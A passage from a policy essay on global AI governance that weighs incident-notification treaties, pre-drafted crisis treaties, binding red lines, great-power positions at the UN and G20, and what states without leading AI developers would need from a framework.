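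The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose lead authors work in Beijing and Cambridge, proposes a wider network in which countries would share information about advanced models and safety incidents under the UN and regularly publish joint tests. It also calls for standard procedures for cross-border investigations, including how to preserve evidence, which would have helped in the example of a model found on rented Australian computers. China would find such a network easier to join than one led by American allies, but the United States would probably stay out.

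It would be sensible to begin with the institutes and the FSB, because they can start within months, and to draft a notification treaty in the meantime. A framework convention could follow if governments ever agree on limits. Starting with the convention would risk years of negotiation without any duty to warn others.

### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

In a March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may not be politically possible before the next crisis. A crisis makes inaction look more harmful and temporarily concentrates authority in a few hands. They want draft treaties ready for when it happens.

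Chatham House bases this on three earlier crises.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values, and banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and expertise to respond. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation. Governments created the Financial Stability Board out of an earlier, weaker body and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Under one reform, a bank that scores above a threshold for its importance to the financial system automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. AI regulators could likewise apply closer supervision and stricter requirements automatically to models on which many essential services depend.

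In May 2017 the WannaCry software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locked their files and demanded a ransom. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Some hospitals shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the attack that evening by registering an internet domain. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but very little changed internationally, because no international body was responsible for such attacks.

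COVID-19 was far worse than either, with an estimated 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths. Yet Chatham House considers it a failure of governance. Countries competed for vaccines and blamed one another, and the WHO was too weak to coordinate them. That judgment is slightly too harsh, since governments did amend the International Health Regulations in 2024, but the changes were small compared with the disaster.

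From these cases, Chatham House identifies four conditions for a successful response: the harm affects all major powers alike, institutions already exist, people agree on what has happened, and someone has the authority to act. An AI crisis could easily lack most of them. If an American company's AI agent shut down a Chinese port, China would suffer the harm while the United States got the blame, and they might disagree about whether it was an accident. A failure that hit banks in both countries on the same day would be a better opportunity for a joint response.

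The recommended preparation is to draft treaties in advance and leave them unsigned. States would agree on the purpose, main duties and wording, and postpone arguments about enforcement and cost. The text should be divided into modules, such as one on finance and one on biological weapons, so that governments can adopt the part that fits the crisis. Where possible, existing bodies should monitor compliance.

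### How well the argument holds up

Chatham House's three cases include a failure and one that changed little outside Britain, so the sample is not limited to successes. But the researchers identified their four conditions after they knew how each crisis had ended. Three cases are also too few to show which conditions matter, because four conditions that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations, and three cases can cover at most three.

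Chernobyl, which Chatham House mentions but does not study in detail, is strong evidence for drafting early. Negotiators moved fast because they had the 1984 guidelines and a ready venue at the IAEA. But Chernobyl weakens the other half of the argument, because the fallout hurt Europe far more than the United States and everyone knew the reactor was Soviet. Equal harm was apparently unnecessary, perhaps because the treaties required so little of any country. A modest notification treaty may therefore need a much smaller shock than a ban on dangerous models.

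Chatham House's example of a prepared text, the Kigali Amendment, is less helpful. Governments adopted the amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators, in 2016, years after the United States had led the drafting. This shows that governments can adopt a draft later, once politics have changed, but it does not show that they would adopt one in the middle of an emergency, because there was no sudden emergency in 2016.

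Crises can also produce bad rules. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every state to act against terrorism and its financing, but did not define terrorism. Some governments then used the order to justify measures against their political opponents. A rushed AI treaty could be similarly vague about what counts as "dangerous AI". Drafting the treaty before a crisis reduces this risk, provided that critics can read the draft.

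Other crises prompt little international action. Chatham House cites climate change as a warning, because decades of worsening harm have led only to inadequate commitments.

The most serious difficulty is that some harm is permanent. Governments could write better banking rules after 2008 because banks still existed to follow them, but no treaty can recall an engineered virus or the copied weights of a dangerous model. A government that dislikes regulation could use Chatham House's forecast as an excuse to wait for a disaster, although Chatham House does not recommend waiting.

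### Should binding limits come first?

Others instead want governments to agree now on what nobody may build or do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asks governments to reach an enforceable agreement on such limits by the end of 2026. They are not going to meet that deadline. The "unacceptable risk" tier in the proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would serve the same purpose. Chatham House also uses the term "red lines", but mainly for thresholds that trigger an emergency procedure when crossed.

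The permanent harms are a good argument for limits. Supporters of limits can also point out that opening a crisis centre is politically easier for a minister than stopping a company from training a model, which makes powerful enemies. Governments could therefore end up preparing for emergencies instead of imposing limits.

The companies' own planning gives some reason for this suspicion. In October, the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the political aftermath of a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months.

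According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and the executives want to shape the laws that American leaders turn to afterwards. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of possible scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Planning for the politics does not show that the companies neglect safety, but they have evidently concluded, as Chatham House did, that whoever has a draft ready after a crisis will have great influence over the rules. Governments that do not write their own drafts may have to work from the industry's.

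AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a related charge, that executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract from the harm their products do today. The executives' motives do not determine whether the danger is real, but the charge is a good reason to have incident reporting also cover ordinary harms, such as fraud and discrimination.

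Prevention and preparedness also depend on each other. A ban on certain models works only if someone notices violations, reports them and has the power to stop them. That takes inspectors, duty officers and legal powers, which a crisis system needs too. Regulators learn from reports of near misses which limits they need. Responders, in turn, depend on limits on release, because they can do little about a dangerous model once millions of people have downloaded it.

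Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of an AI crisis that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. Limits that halve the chance would reduce this to $5 billion, and so would a response that halves the damage. Together they would reduce it to $2.5 billion. But if the damage is permanent and nobody can contain it, only prevention reduces the expected loss.

A notification treaty and a treaty on limits compete for negotiators' time. Diplomats who get three months of their leaders' attention after a crisis may have to choose which one to finish. They should probably finish the notification treaty first, because it is easier to agree on, and include in it a commitment to begin talks on limits by a fixed date.

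### Where governments stand

On 6 July 2026 the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva for governments, companies, academics and civil society. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make binding rules. A UN scientific panel had just published a report on the opportunities and risks of AI. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). His fellow co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the UN was the body that could deal with this, and asked whether its members would act.

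The disagreement became clearer on 23 September, when France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments to set safeguards. Amodei wanted states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse.

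Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the companies were right and that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He promised to put AI at the centre of the G20's discussions when Britain leads the group in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt to constrain AI with new global governance structures. President Trump had said much the same the day before.

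China prefers to work through the UN. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the World Internet Conference report, which Chinese institutions largely wrote, calls for the UN to be at the centre of the system. The report also criticises export controls, arguing that they make countries less willing to cooperate. The United States is unlikely to give up its chip export controls in return for a seat in such a system.

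Within three days of rejecting new structures at the Security Council, the United States nevertheless promised to set up the incident line with China. American officials apparently object more to permanent bodies with authority over AI companies than to exchanging warnings. This favours a notification treaty that uses existing offices and leaves each government in charge of its own companies.

Britain's G20 presidency is probably the best opportunity in the next year. The FSB reports to the G20, so Miliband could ask for a procedure for AI-related financial shocks without proposing a new institution. The United States could block the request, because the G20 works by consensus. But American banks would suffer in such a shock too, which gives the US government a reason to agree.

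### What states without leading AI companies need

Ambassador Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chaired the Global Dialogue, pointed out that the developers of the most advanced models are concentrated in the United States and China. Other countries use the same models but have no developer to contact and no law that binds the developers. A framework would be worthwhile for these countries if it gave them warnings, help and a say in decisions.

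Warnings should go to every member at the same time, including those that have contributed nothing. The nuclear notification treaty already works roughly like this, since the IAEA informs countries that have no reactors. A warning also has to reach someone who can use it. Staffing one desk around the clock takes five people, which is a lot for a small ministry, but if ten small states shared a regional office, each would pay for only half a post. The office would need permission to contact their hospitals and power companies directly, because a warning that waits in a foreign ministry until morning would arrive too late to help.

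Technical help has to start before a crisis. Under the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, countries can ask the IAEA for help with emergency plans, laws and training, and states that provide assistance must consider the needs of developing countries when deciding whether to charge. For AI, Chatham House suggests regional crisis hubs and shared laboratories where countries could have evidence analysed. Deciding who pays is harder. If an American or Chinese company's AI agent disables a small country's customs system, it would be unfair to bill that country for foreign experts. Governments avoided the question of liability after Chernobyl, but an AI treaty could at least create an emergency fund, with the largest contributions coming from countries that have large AI developers.

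Small states also need a say in deciding whether an event is a crisis, or powerful governments may overlook harm that does not affect them. Any affected state should be able to demand a decision within hours. The developer's home government should have to give evidence but not have a veto. The WHO's director-general can already declare a health emergency over the objections of the country concerned, although an equivalent official for AI would face much stronger pressure from the US and Chinese governments.

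Nuclear governance is a poor model in this respect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the Security Council's five permanent members have nuclear weapons while denying them to others, and that states without them have always contested this. The financial reforms after 2008 had a similar fault, because poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little influence over the new rules.

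These countries have something to bargain with. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites research on the central bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise in return to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Countries that accept common rules under an AI agreement could likewise get access to safe models and computing power.

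Small countries could also offer to cooperate in an emergency. A stolen model may turn up on rented machines in any country, and only that country's government can order a search. Some middle-sized countries have even more influence. Singapore and Switzerland can host talks between rivals, and the Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. If such countries negotiated together, they could agree to help only if they receive warnings and have a say in emergency declarations.
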